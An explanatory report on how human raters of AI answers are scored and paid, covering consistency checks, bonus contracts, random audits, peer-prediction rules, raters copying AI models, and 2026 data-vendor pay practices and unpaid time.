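A rater can answer repeated questions with perfect consistency without reading them, most simply by always choosing the answer on the left. The payer can catch this by swapping the two answers the second time, as the similarity researchers did. A rater might also recognize a repeated question and remember the earlier choice, or look it up in a file of past answers. A longer delay between the two showings makes the choice harder to remember but no harder to look up.

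A simple rule such as "choose the longer answer" is harder to catch because it gives the same result every time, whatever the order of the answers or the delay between repeats. Applying it takes a few seconds per pair. Asking the same chatbot each time would also give fairly consistent labels. The payer can catch the length rule by including gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Self-consistency alone is a poor basis for a bonus because it gives raters a reason to use such shortcuts.

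Honest raters can also be consistently wrong. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who misreads an instruction the same way every time will pass any repeat test. To detect this, the payer has to ask raters how they understood the instructions, or look for groups of raters who answer the same items in systematically different ways.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes a way to check a rater's consistency without repeating questions. If a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and answer 2 to answer 3, they should prefer answer 1 to answer 3. All three labels are new, so the payer doesn't pay twice for the same one. But a rater who answers at random contradicts themselves on only a quarter of such triples, compared with half of repeated questions, so the payer needs more triples to catch them. The test is also unfair to a rater who has good reason to use different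 criteria for different pairs, such as grammar for two of them and fluency for the third. It doesn't catch a rater who always prefers the longer answer, because those preferences are consistent. And it can't be used when raters rank all the answers at once, as InstructGPT's did, because a ranking can't contain this kind of contradiction.

### Turning a score into pay

Once the payer has a score, it needs a rule for paying on it. Suppose a rater passes $S$ out of $n$ checks. A binary contract pays a base $w_0$, plus a bonus $b$ if $S$ reaches a cutoff $k$. A linear contract pays in proportion to the score:

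$$w_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases} w_0 + b & \text{if } S \ge k\\ w_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{linear}} = x + y\,\frac{S}{n}$$

For example, a binary contract might pay $800 a week plus $100 for passing at least 43 of 50 checks. A linear contract might pay $700 plus $4 for each check passed.

Liu and colleagues compare both contracts with an ideal in which the payer can see how careful the rater is and pays just enough to make the effort worthwhile. Compared with that ideal, the payer loses the extra money raters need to accept uncertain pay. This amount is roughly proportional to the variance of their pay.

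For the linear contract the calculation is short. If each check has a chance $q$ of passing, the variance of pay is

$$\frac{y^2\,q(1-q)}{n}$$

The payer doesn't need a larger $y$ when it does more checks, so the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Under a binary contract, which pays a bonus only to raters who score above a cutoff, a rater who takes the desired level of care will sometimes miss the bonus, however many checks the payer does. This is because the payer must set the cutoff close to the score expected at that level of care. If the cutoff were much lower, raters would know they could take a little less care and still be nearly certain of the bonus.

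The mathematics is simplest when each check gives a score that varies around the rater's true quality in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the rater's quality is $z$ standard errors above the cutoff. A little more effort raises the chance of a bonus by √n φ(z), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The rater stops adding effort when the gain equals the cost of a little more effort, $E'$:

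$$b\sqrt{n}\,\varphi(z) = E' \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad P(\text{fail}) \approx \frac{\varphi(z)}{z} = \frac{E'}{b\,z\sqrt{n}}$$

The first equation implies that $z$ grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the chance of failing and the payer's loss shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss by 75% with the linear contract and by about 56% with the binary one. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the linear contract's rate.

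These rates describe only how fast the loss shrinks, and the loss itself can be small. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the linear contract's loss with n checks is about 0.0123/n, while the payer's ideal gain is about 0.30. With 20 checks, the loss is about 0.2% of the ideal gain. By a rough calculation, a binary contract with a cutoff of 18 would lose about 0.5% in the same setting, so the choice between them hardly matters there.

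The quality of the checks matters much more. That simulation assumes careful raters give the same answer to a repeated question 99% of the time. If they do so only 68% of the time, the linear contract's loss with 20 checks rises to about 9%. The payer then has to attach more money to each check to give the same incentive, and luck affects every result more.

The simulation also allows negative pay. With 20 checks, a rater who answers by coin flip would typically end the job owing the payer money under either contract. A real vendor couldn't enforce that debt, so it would have to offer smaller incentives or pay careful raters more than the minimum.

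### When the cutoff works better

One of the two assumptions behind the case for linear contracts is that raters dislike risk. If they care only about their average pay, a linear contract achieves the ideal result with any number of checks, even one, because they don't mind if luck changes what they earn.

The other assumption is that raters can adjust their effort by any amount. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, assume instead that a worker chooses from a finite list of actions, and they reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the loss from a binary contract shrinks exponentially as the payer collects more data. No contract can improve on that rate, and the loss from linear contracts shrinks much more slowly.

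Suppose raters must choose between being careful on every item and being careful on 80% of items. On the 95% gold questions, they then match the key 95% or 86% of the time. The payer can set the cutoff just above 86%. Careful raters will hardly ever fail, and raters won't have the option of being slightly less careful and still passing. By Frick and colleagues' formula, once there are many checks, every 50 more would cut the loss by about 95%. But if raters can also choose to be careful on 99% of items, doing so lowers their match rate by less than half a point, which a few hundred checks can't detect.

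Frick and colleagues also found that the bonus cutoff should be as lenient as possible without making slacking worthwhile. With plenty of data, the main waste comes from careful workers losing the bonus through bad luck. They cite a survey of companies that pay bonuses, in which the most common practice was to give the bonus to at least 75% of workers.

Liu and colleagues argue that effort in rating is naturally continuous, since a rater can skim a little more on any given day. That seems right for a rater's average over a month, but on a single comparison the rater may have only a few real options: reading both answers, skimming them or just clicking, for example. A payer shouldn't count on the exponential rate, but a cutoff has other advantages. A pass-or-fail bonus is easy to explain, and the golden-questions researchers argue that it gives the payer clearer control over how careful a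 rater will be. Either contract wastes money on tasks where more effort doesn't improve the ratings.

### Paying for a random sample

When evaluating every contribution would cost too much, as in a dialog market, the payer needs a rule for basing pay on an evaluated sample. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* gives the example of someone who sets aside $100 to improve a Wikipedia page and gets about 500 edits, ranging from single-character changes to major revisions, which leaves an average of about 20 cents per edit.

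Ought's baseline solution is a random audit. The payer evaluates each task in depth with probability ε. If it evaluates a task, it decides on a fair reward, $r$, and pays $r/ε$. It pays nothing for the other tasks. The expected payment for each task is therefore ε × $r/ε$ = $r$, the fair reward. Contributors don't know which tasks the payer will evaluate, so they have a reason to do all of them well.

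Suppose each comparison is worth 50 cents and the payer audits 5% of them. An audited comparison pays $10 and the others pay nothing. A rater who does 200 comparisons earns $100 on average. The standard deviation of the total is

$$r\sqrt{N\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)} = 0.50\sqrt{200\times 19} \approx \$31$$

About one rater in sixteen would get $50 or less for the same work. Ought recognizes that real people would not accept this much risk and presents the rule as a starting point for reducing the variance.

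Most of the variance in pay comes from how many audits a rater happens to get. If 10% of the rater's comparisons are worth nothing and the rest are worth 50 cents, average pay is $90 and the standard deviation is about $29. If the payer instead audits exactly ten of the 200, still paying $10 for each good one, the average stays at $90 and the standard deviation falls to about $9.50. The payer would have to choose the ten after the rater submits the whole batch, since a rater who knew the audits were over could stop trying.

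Raters can't recognize an audited item the way they might recognize a gold question, because the payer chooses what to audit after the rater has finished. But an auditor still has no answer key for close calls, and audits share the other problems with expert checks. It is also hard to name a fair price for a single contribution. Ought suggests asking the evaluator easier questions, such as which of two contributions helped more or how much worse off the payer would be without one of them, and working out the price from the answers.

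### Predicting the reward for everything else

Ought also proposes paying for unaudited work by training a model on the audited tasks to predict what the others are worth. The model can use the contributor's record, other people's votes and the content of the work. The payer gives the evaluated reward for audited tasks and the predicted reward for the rest. If a prediction is very uncertain, the payer can gather more information before paying. Contributors then earn close to 50 cents for each task, instead of $10 or nothing.

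People can game the predictions. Ought gives the example of a discussion site where long comments get the highest ratings. If the site starts to pay automatically for length, it will soon fill up with long, bad comments. For preference raters, the model might come to reward time on the page or long explanations, which are just as easy to fake. If a rater can raise the predicted reward by 10 cents just by writing more, they gain about $19 on the 190 comparisons in a batch that nobody audits. If the model relies on a rater's record instead, someone with a good record can do careless work until the audits reveal it. Ought expects better machine-learning techniques to help, along with paying people for signals that predict quality well, but it doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

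A standard statistical correction would remove the profit from fooling the model. The payer gives every task its predicted reward $\hat r$ and uses the audits to correct the errors:

$$\text{pay} = \begin{cases} \hat r + \dfrac{r-\hat r}{\varepsilon} & \text{if audited}\\[2mm] \hat r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average payment is $r$ however wrong the prediction is. A rater who inflates every prediction by 10 cents gains $20 over 200 tasks but loses $2 on each of the ten or so that are audited, so on average they gain nothing. The standard deviation of pay for 200 tasks also falls, from $31 to about $6 if the predictions are typically off by 10 cents.

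With the correction, an audited task can reduce a rater's pay, so the payer would have to take the deductions out of a larger weekly total and explain them. The correction also works only if the audits are right. If long explanations impress the reviewers too, they will raise $r$ along with the prediction, and the rater will keep the extra money.

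## Paying raters for agreement with one another

Gold questions and audits both need someone who already knows a good answer. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that work without such a person. The payer gives the same comparison to two or more raters and pays each according to how their report relates to the others'.

### Why always choosing the first answer pays

The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays two raters whenever they choose the same answer. Suppose each match is worth $1, and the better answer is equally likely to appear first or second. Two careful raters who each pick the better answer 80% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they each earn an average of 68 cents per comparison. Two raters who always choose the first answer each earn $1 every time without reading anything.

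This lazy arrangement is what economists call an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. If everyone else always chooses the first answer, a rater who starts to read will match them only half the time and earn 50 cents per comparison on average. Careful work is also an equilibrium, though it pays less than the lazy one. A rater whose partner is careful earns 68 cents by working and 50 cents by clicking, so careful work lasts as long as the extra 18 cents more than makes up for the effort.

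### Treating a report as a forecast

Paying for simple agreement also discourages raters from reporting anything unusual. Suppose raters are looking for harmful answers, and each rater sees harm in 10% of them. When one rater sees harm, a second rater sees it 40% of the time. A rater who sees harm is then more likely to be paid for calling the answer safe, because "safe" will match the second rater's report 60% of the time.

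Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a working paper published as an article the next year, solved this problem by treating each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. The payer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives people the best average score when they state the true probability. One such rule is

$$1-(x-f)^2$$

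where $f$ is the forecast probability that the other rater says "harmful" and $x$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. In the example, a report of "harmful" counts as a forecast of 40%, and a report of "safe" as a forecast of about 7%. A rater who has seen harm scores 0.76 on average by saying so and 0.65 by saying "safe".

Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium under their rule. However, the payer has to know the 40% and 7% figures in advance, and another equilibrium pays more than honesty. If everyone always says "safe", each report scores 0.996, compared with an average of 0.92 if everyone is honest.

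### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, got around the need for advance knowledge by asking people for predictions. Everyone gives their own answer and also estimates what share of people will give each answer. The score for choosing answer $k$ is

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who chose it and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

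Suppose raters compare a blunt answer with a polite one, and 30% prefer the blunt one. Those who prefer it predict that 40% of raters will choose it, and the others predict 20%. The average prediction is about 25%. Choosing the blunt answer scores +0.20, because it was more popular than predicted, and choosing the polite one scores −0.05.

The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who likes the blunt answer will usually think it is more popular than other people expect, and so will expect a good score for saying they like it. Prelec showed that honest answers give the best expected score even to people who believe they are in the minority.

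### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that the truth serum needs very many people to answer each question, which a payer usually can't afford. It adds that a later version for small groups pays the most when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

Their own rule uses the fact that each rater does many comparisons. It pays for agreement on a shared comparison and subtracts agreement across different comparisons. If Ana and Ben both judge pair 1, Ana alone judges pair 2 and Ben alone judges pair 3, the score for pair 1 is

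$$\mathbf 1[\text{Ana}_1=\text{Ben}_1]-\mathbf 1[\text{Ana}_2=\text{Ben}_3]$$

where each bracket is worth 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The second bracket measures how often the two would match by chance or habit. Neither rater knows which comparisons the payer will use for which purpose.

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the shared comparison | Agreement across different comparisons | Average score |
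|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully and are right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always choose the first answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both flip coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One judges carefully, the other always chooses the first answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays more. In general, if the two raters are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and the first answer is better in a share $\pi$ of comparisons, the average score is

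$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The payer should therefore shuffle the order of the answers. If the better answer came first 90% of the time, two careful raters would score only 0.065.

Under the formula, the reward for care also depends on the partner's accuracy. A rater who goes from guessing to 80% accuracy gains an average of 0.18 points per comparison with a partner who is right 80% of the time, but only 0.06 with one who is right 60% of the time. If care costs the rater 10 cents per comparison, the payer must offer 56 cents a point in the first case and $1.67 in the second. The scores are also noisy. A careful pair's average over 100 shared comparisons would typically be off by about 0.07 points, and the payer would have to buy 100 extra labels to calculate it.

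The proofs concern average pay and assume that a rater values each extra dollar equally. A bonus for passing a cutoff breaks that assumption. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, a 2025 paper, examines which rules keep raters honest even then and finds that they require fairly simple scores.

### Scales with more than two options

Raters often score on a scale instead of making a plain choice. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) showed that rewarding exact matches on a scale can encourage people to report less precisely. Suppose two people grade essays from 1 to 5. When one thinks an essay deserves a 1, the other is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 1 or a 2. They can match more often if each reports 1 for every essay they think deserves a 1 or a 2.

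Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given one another on 104 questions. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for only about a third of the questions with three options and for none of the questions with more options.

Their solution, correlated agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of reports $i$ and $j$, the payer calculates

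$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)\,P(j)$$

which is positive if the two reports occur together more often than chance would predict. Any such pair counts as a match. A 1 and a 2 would already match, so the graders gain nothing by blurring them. With only two options, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

Shnayder and colleagues proved that correlated agreement is "informed truthful", which means that no strategy pays better than honesty and any strategy that ignores the output being rated pays less. The rule may still give raters no reason to make fine distinctions. If "slightly better" and "much better" correlate with the same reports from other raters, it pays equally for both. The payer can estimate the correlations from the labels, but the proof requires a number of tasks that grows with the cube of the number of options. A nine-point scale like the one in OpenAI's summarization project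 would need about 90 times as many tasks as a two-way choice.

### A shared shortcut pays better than careful work

All these proofs assume that raters learn something about a comparison only by doing the job, but anyone can see which answer is longer. Suppose two raters always pick the longer answer, which is equally likely to appear first or second. They agree on every shared comparison and on half of the unrelated ones, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Careful raters score 0.18 and would have to be right every time to reach 0.5.

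Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that for any rule that pays on raters' reports alone and doesn't need to know the distribution of good judgments in advance, there are situations in which all the raters would be better off using a shortcut. The payer sees only the labels, and labels based on length can look just as informative as labels based on quality. Shnayder and colleagues accept this, and note that their rule is safe if honest judgments are more strongly correlated than those made using any shortcut.

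Two raters can outscore careful workers by consulting the same AI model. If each query gives the model's usual choice 95% of the time, their labels agree about 90% of the time and score 0.40, over twice the 0.18 that careful work earns. The raters don't need to know each other or intend to collude. If the model is right 80% of the time, a rater who copies it still earns 0.18 for no effort when paired with a careful partner.

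The payer can discourage a shared shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, by comparing some labels with an expert's. Gao and colleagues found that paying a flat rate for the remaining labels requires fewer of these checks than paying for agreement. Suppose care costs a rater 10 cents per comparison, and a checked label earns $2 if it matches the expert's. Careful raters match the expert 80% of the time and those who pick the longer answer match 50%, so care earns an extra 60 cents on average for each checked label. If the other labels earn a flat rate, the payer has to check one label in six to make care worthwhile.

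Suppose the unchecked labels earn 20 cents a point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and everyone else picks the longer answer. A rater who starts reading the answers loses the 0.5 points, or 10 cents, on every unchecked label. The payer has to check about 29% of labels to make reading worthwhile.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful. Gao and colleagues' proof answers this objection well when raters have a shortcut available, but it assumes that rewards cost the payer nothing, as with grades or points. Gao and colleagues also report that a grading system with spot checks and flat rewards worked well in a large university class over three years.

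### What people did in experiments

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested an early form of peer prediction on Mechanical Turk in a 2014 experiment, *Trick or Treat*. Players read a story about children collecting Halloween candy. Each child secretly gets M&M's or gummy bears from a house whose type nobody knows, then tells a clown which candy it was. The clown pays each child according to what all the children say. Because all the candy came from the same house, one player's candy was a clue to the others'. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds, and each player received $1 plus their average payment per round.

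| Payment rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all make the same claim | Games that settled on claims unrelated to the candy | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Agreeing on either candy pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | None |
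| Unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Players could not talk to one another, but many still found the profitable claim within a few minutes. Making unanimity unprofitable mostly stopped this, but it did not make groups honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded.

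Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. The experiment shows that people can learn to coordinate under a payment rule when they would otherwise have been honest. It doesn't show that flat pay produces careful ratings, because telling the truth in this game took no effort. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either candy. The experiment did not test Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule or correlated agreement, which pay nothing for always making the same claim.

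Other results are more encouraging. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Faltings, Pu and Tran in which uninformative agreement did not seem to be a problem. The task had many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same one without talking. Gao and colleagues describe a field test of the Bayesian Truth Serum by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, who asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had used questionable research practices. More of them admitted it when the survey used the truth serum. People rarely have a reason to confess falsely, so the extra admissions were probably honest. The serum was also one of the two schemes that succeeded in the fourteen-scheme experiment on Mechanical Turk. None of these studies asked people to judge AI answers. Raters have to work to find the truth, which the surveyed psychologists already knew.

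### Raters who want to steer the model

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, adapt peer prediction to preference data. In their model, a rater makes two choices: how much effort to put into a comparison, and whether to report the result truthfully. The model makes the same assumptions about preferences that developers make when they train a reward model. The researchers want a payment rule to have three properties:

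- *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility* presumably means that raters can't settle into a stable habit of giving labels that ignore the answers, such as always choosing the first.
- *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* is a variant of a standard requirement, that honesty should be each rater's best choice if the others are honest.
- *Effort competitiveness* presumably means that careful raters should come out ahead of careless ones.

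Manyika and colleagues propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but say only that they "hope to prove" it can have all three properties. If it relies on raters' reports alone, it will also have to handle raters who take the same shortcut.

Peer prediction also assumes that raters care only about their pay. That isn't true of a restaurant owner who reviews a competitor, or of a rater who wants the model to favor a political party. A few cents per label won't outweigh a rater's strong wish to influence millions of conversations.

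Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use medians to combine the labels, so that raters gain little by exaggerating. For example, suppose five raters want a model's formality set at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 on some scale. If the developer uses the average, 4.6, the last rater can raise it to 6.8 by claiming to want 20, but the median stays at 4. The drawback is that a median ignores how strongly people feel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a general tradeoff between removing the incentive to manipulate the result and getting the best final model.

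Liu and colleagues describe another approach by Hao and Duan, in which the developer deals with the same raters repeatedly and gradually learns which one is most accurate. Raters who distort their reports lose influence over time. This approach needs later evidence of who was right, which is hard to get for matters of taste.

### Scoring raters who may be copying an AI

The payer can stop rewarding a shortcut if it knows what the shortcut is. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the payer first labels the comparisons with an AI model, then applies correlated agreement separately to those on which the AI chose A and those on which it chose B.

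Suppose two raters always copy that model's choices. Among the comparisons where it chose A, they agree on every shared one and every unrelated one, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Careful raters still agree more on shared comparisons than on unrelated ones, because they notice when the AI is wrong. If the AI and both raters are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the careful raters' score falls from 0.18 to about 0.12, while the copiers' falls from 0.5 to zero. The same method should work against raters who pick the longer answer, if the payer groups the comparisons by which answer is longer.

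In practice, the same model can give different labels on different occasions. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that two sets of labels from one model often stayed correlated even after controlling for a third set. But when the payer used the same model as the copiers, human raters were still more strongly correlated with one another than the copiers were with anyone. The method can therefore catch raters who copy or guess on some items. Raters who form an honest opinion and then blend it with the AI's can't be caught reliably, though few people trying to avoid work would do that.

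The researchers also tried the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each labeled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 50% would be no better than chance. The new method averaged 85%, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement. In the trials with the least favorable mixtures of cheats, the figures were 77% and 43%, so ordinary correlated agreement ranked cheats above real raters more often than not.

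An 85% success rate is useful for deciding whose work to audit but too low for docking pay. Some real raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult items or some of them were cheating too. The models in the study are also old. A newer model may agree with careful people so often that the two are hard to tell apart, and a payer has to guess which of many models its raters are using.

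Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to AI models instead of people, rewarding honest and informative answers on tasks where strong supervision isn't available. Like human raters, models can take the same shortcuts as one another, especially if they learned from similar data.

### Honest minority views

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed their rule for questions with a right answer, such as whether an image contains adult content. On a question of taste, it can punish honesty. Suppose every comparison has a blunt answer and a polite one in random order, and 30% of raters always prefer the blunt one:

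| Rater | Agreement with a random other rater | Agreement across different comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly prefers polite answers | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Honestly prefers blunt answers | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Always chooses the first answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A rater who honestly prefers blunt answers earns less than one who doesn't read the answers, and would earn the most by pretending to like politeness. The proof that honesty pays best doesn't cover this case. Shnayder and colleagues explain that raters can differ in skill, but every pair must be positively correlated, and raters who prefer blunt answers always disagree with those who prefer polite ones. The developer's data would therefore understate the size of the minority.

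One reply is to compare raters only with others like them. Two raters who prefer blunt answers would then score 0.5 together. This works well if the payer already knows something relevant to group people by, such as their language or profession. If it forms groups from the labels instead, raters who always pick the longer answer would make a perfectly consistent group and earn the top score. And if some groups earned more than others, people would have a reason to misreport their group.

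The other reply is to ask raters to predict other people's choices, as the Bayesian Truth Serum does. In the earlier example, the 30% who liked the blunt answer scored higher than the majority because people had underestimated how many of them there were. If everyone had correctly predicted 30%, both choices would have scored zero, and a minority rater would have lost nothing by being honest.

But predictions are extra work, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people can reason about probabilities well enough to make good ones. The truth serum also needs many raters for each comparison, while a typical preference dataset has one or two. A developer could reasonably use it for a few hundred contested questions, such as how blunt a model should be about a user's bad business plan, with a hundred or more people answering each. For ordinary comparisons of taste, it is safer not to base pay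 on agreement.

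## How AI data workers are paid in 2026 and how the work is gamed

AI developers buy much of their rating work from data vendors, which hire the raters or find them through other companies. A rater's pay therefore depends on the deal between developer and vendor as well as on how well the rater judges answers. Some raters have found ways to collect money for work they didn't do. Vendors use identity checks and monitoring to stop them, and a privacy group has complained to European regulators about these methods.

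### From developer to vendor to rater

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counted at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The count relies on public sources, so the real number is probably higher. Some vendors, such as Telus and Appen, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract the workers themselves. Others, such as Mercor and Scale AI, run platforms where large numbers of independent contractors pick up work. Scale AI's platform for training chatbots is called Outlier.

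GlobalLogic, whose workers rate AI answers for Google, gets some of those workers through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity.

Who bears the loss from bad labels depends on whether and when someone catches them. If a reviewer does, the vendor can often refuse to pay the rater. Raters also lose pay when reviewers mistake good labels for bad ones. If bad labels come to light after delivery, the vendor may lose the customer, and Silva found vendors that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. If nobody catches them, the developer trains on them and may never know.

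A vendor can also lose a contract for reasons that have little to do with quality. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which got about 30% of its revenue from Google. About a year earlier, raters on the Google project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove that the raise was the cause. Still, vendors that saw this happen have a reason to keep wages down.

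The vendor's incentives also depend on how its contract is priced. Suppose a developer pays a fixed $1 per comparison, and the vendor pays the rater 50 cents and spends 20 cents on review. The vendor keeps 30 cents, and would keep 50 if it skipped the review. Mercor's *Incentive Structures* describes an alternative called cost-plus, in which the vendor and developer agree on the rater's pay and the vendor charges a fixed percentage of it. If the fee is 30%, the vendor earns $12 an hour from a rater paid $40 and $24 from a rater paid $80. The vendor then has no incentive to hire the cheapest people it can find, but, as Mercor admits, it gains by recommending people who are more expensive than the job requires.

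### Hourly pay, pay per task and pay per accepted task

| Basis of pay | If an item takes twice as long as expected | If a reviewer rejects the work | Easiest way to earn more without doing better work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | The payer covers the extra time | The rater keeps the money but may lose future work | Work slowly |
| Hourly, with a limit on paid time per task | The rater works for nothing after the limit | The rater keeps the money but may lose future work | Skip long items |
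| Per task | The rater's hourly earnings halve | The rater keeps the money but may lose future work | Rush, and choose easy items |
| Per accepted task | The rater's hourly earnings halve | The rater gets nothing | Rush wherever reviewers won't notice |

Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project, and says many of the top labs it works with use it. It argues that raters paid a fixed price per task take shortcuts and avoid hard items. It also says instructions change so often that the parties have to keep renegotiating the price, which can take weeks. Mercor sells hourly labor, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it offers no data on quality. But its claim that per-task raters rush agrees with the planet-hunting experiment on Mechanical Turk.

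Hourly pay lets raters dawdle. Mercor mentions capping the paid time for each task as one remedy, but warns that this puts people off complex work. A Telus worker described such a cap to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The worker might have to check whether a three-hour YouTube video breaks the rules, but would be paid for only five minutes. At $15 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on the video gets $1.25, or $7.50 an hour, while one who only glances at it still earns the full rate. The cap therefore turns hourly pay into a piece rate for the items that need the most care.

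A former Outlier worker described harsher timers. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker hadn't finished. On another, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Under this rule, someone who tests a well-behaved model thoroughly and finds no fault earns nothing, the same as someone who didn't try, even though the result is useful to the developer. The rule also gives testers a reason to report faults that don't exist.

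Crowdwork platforms typically pay per task, and only if the client approves the result, according to Silva. A rater who completes 12 tasks an hour at $2 each expects $24, but gets $19.20 if the client rejects a fifth of them. The rater can't know beforehand how much work will be rejected.

### Advertised rates and what raters receive

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the platforms' own job listings. On December 4, 2026, 3,988 open roles stated a rate. The table gives the median for the best- and worst-paying platforms in several categories:

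| Category | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Any work in English | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

Pay varies partly because platforms recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same category of work, though the categories are broad and the jobs may not be very similar. Some individual listings advertise higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported offers of $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed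 matter physics.

A listing doesn't guarantee any work at that rate. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center analyzed thousands of job postings from the vendor Mindrift and concluded that they came with no guarantee of work. It argued that companies sign up workers partly to impress potential clients.

Few people seem to work full days at expert rates. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or about an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, the median advertised rate for math and science roles open to US residents. The average doesn't show how many hours people worked or wanted to work, and many of Mercor's jobs pay less than $90 an hour.

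At the low-paid end of the market, a Venezuelan living in Colombia earned between 5 and 25 cents per task across five platforms, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report. At 10 cents a task, she would have to finish one every two minutes to make $3 an hour.

Unpaid time can cut a contractor's real hourly pay well below the advertised rate. Suppose a contractor accepts a job at $90 an hour, spends five hours on unpaid tests and training, and gets ten hours of work before the project ends. The contractor has earned $900 for 15 hours, or $60 an hour. If the vendor also refuses to pay for two of the ten hours, the average falls to $48. Unpaid hours reduce the average less on a longer project, so contractors care how long the work will last. A vendor that won't tell them is withholding information they need to estimate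 their real pay.

Unpaid time was common among the US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity in 2025. Of those surveyed, 53% received no pay for qualification tests. About a quarter received none for training, rising to 56% among independent contractors. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them for time without tasks.

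The workers' median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. Counting three hours of unpaid waiting lowers the hourly wage to $13.59, and counting eight hours lowers it to $11.76. Only 22 people in the survey had calculated their own hourly pay with waiting included, and 16 of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

The survey took place more than a year before the rate card and mostly reached people in ordinary rating jobs, not specialists, so the gap between $15 and the advertised $90 does not measure the effect of unpaid time.

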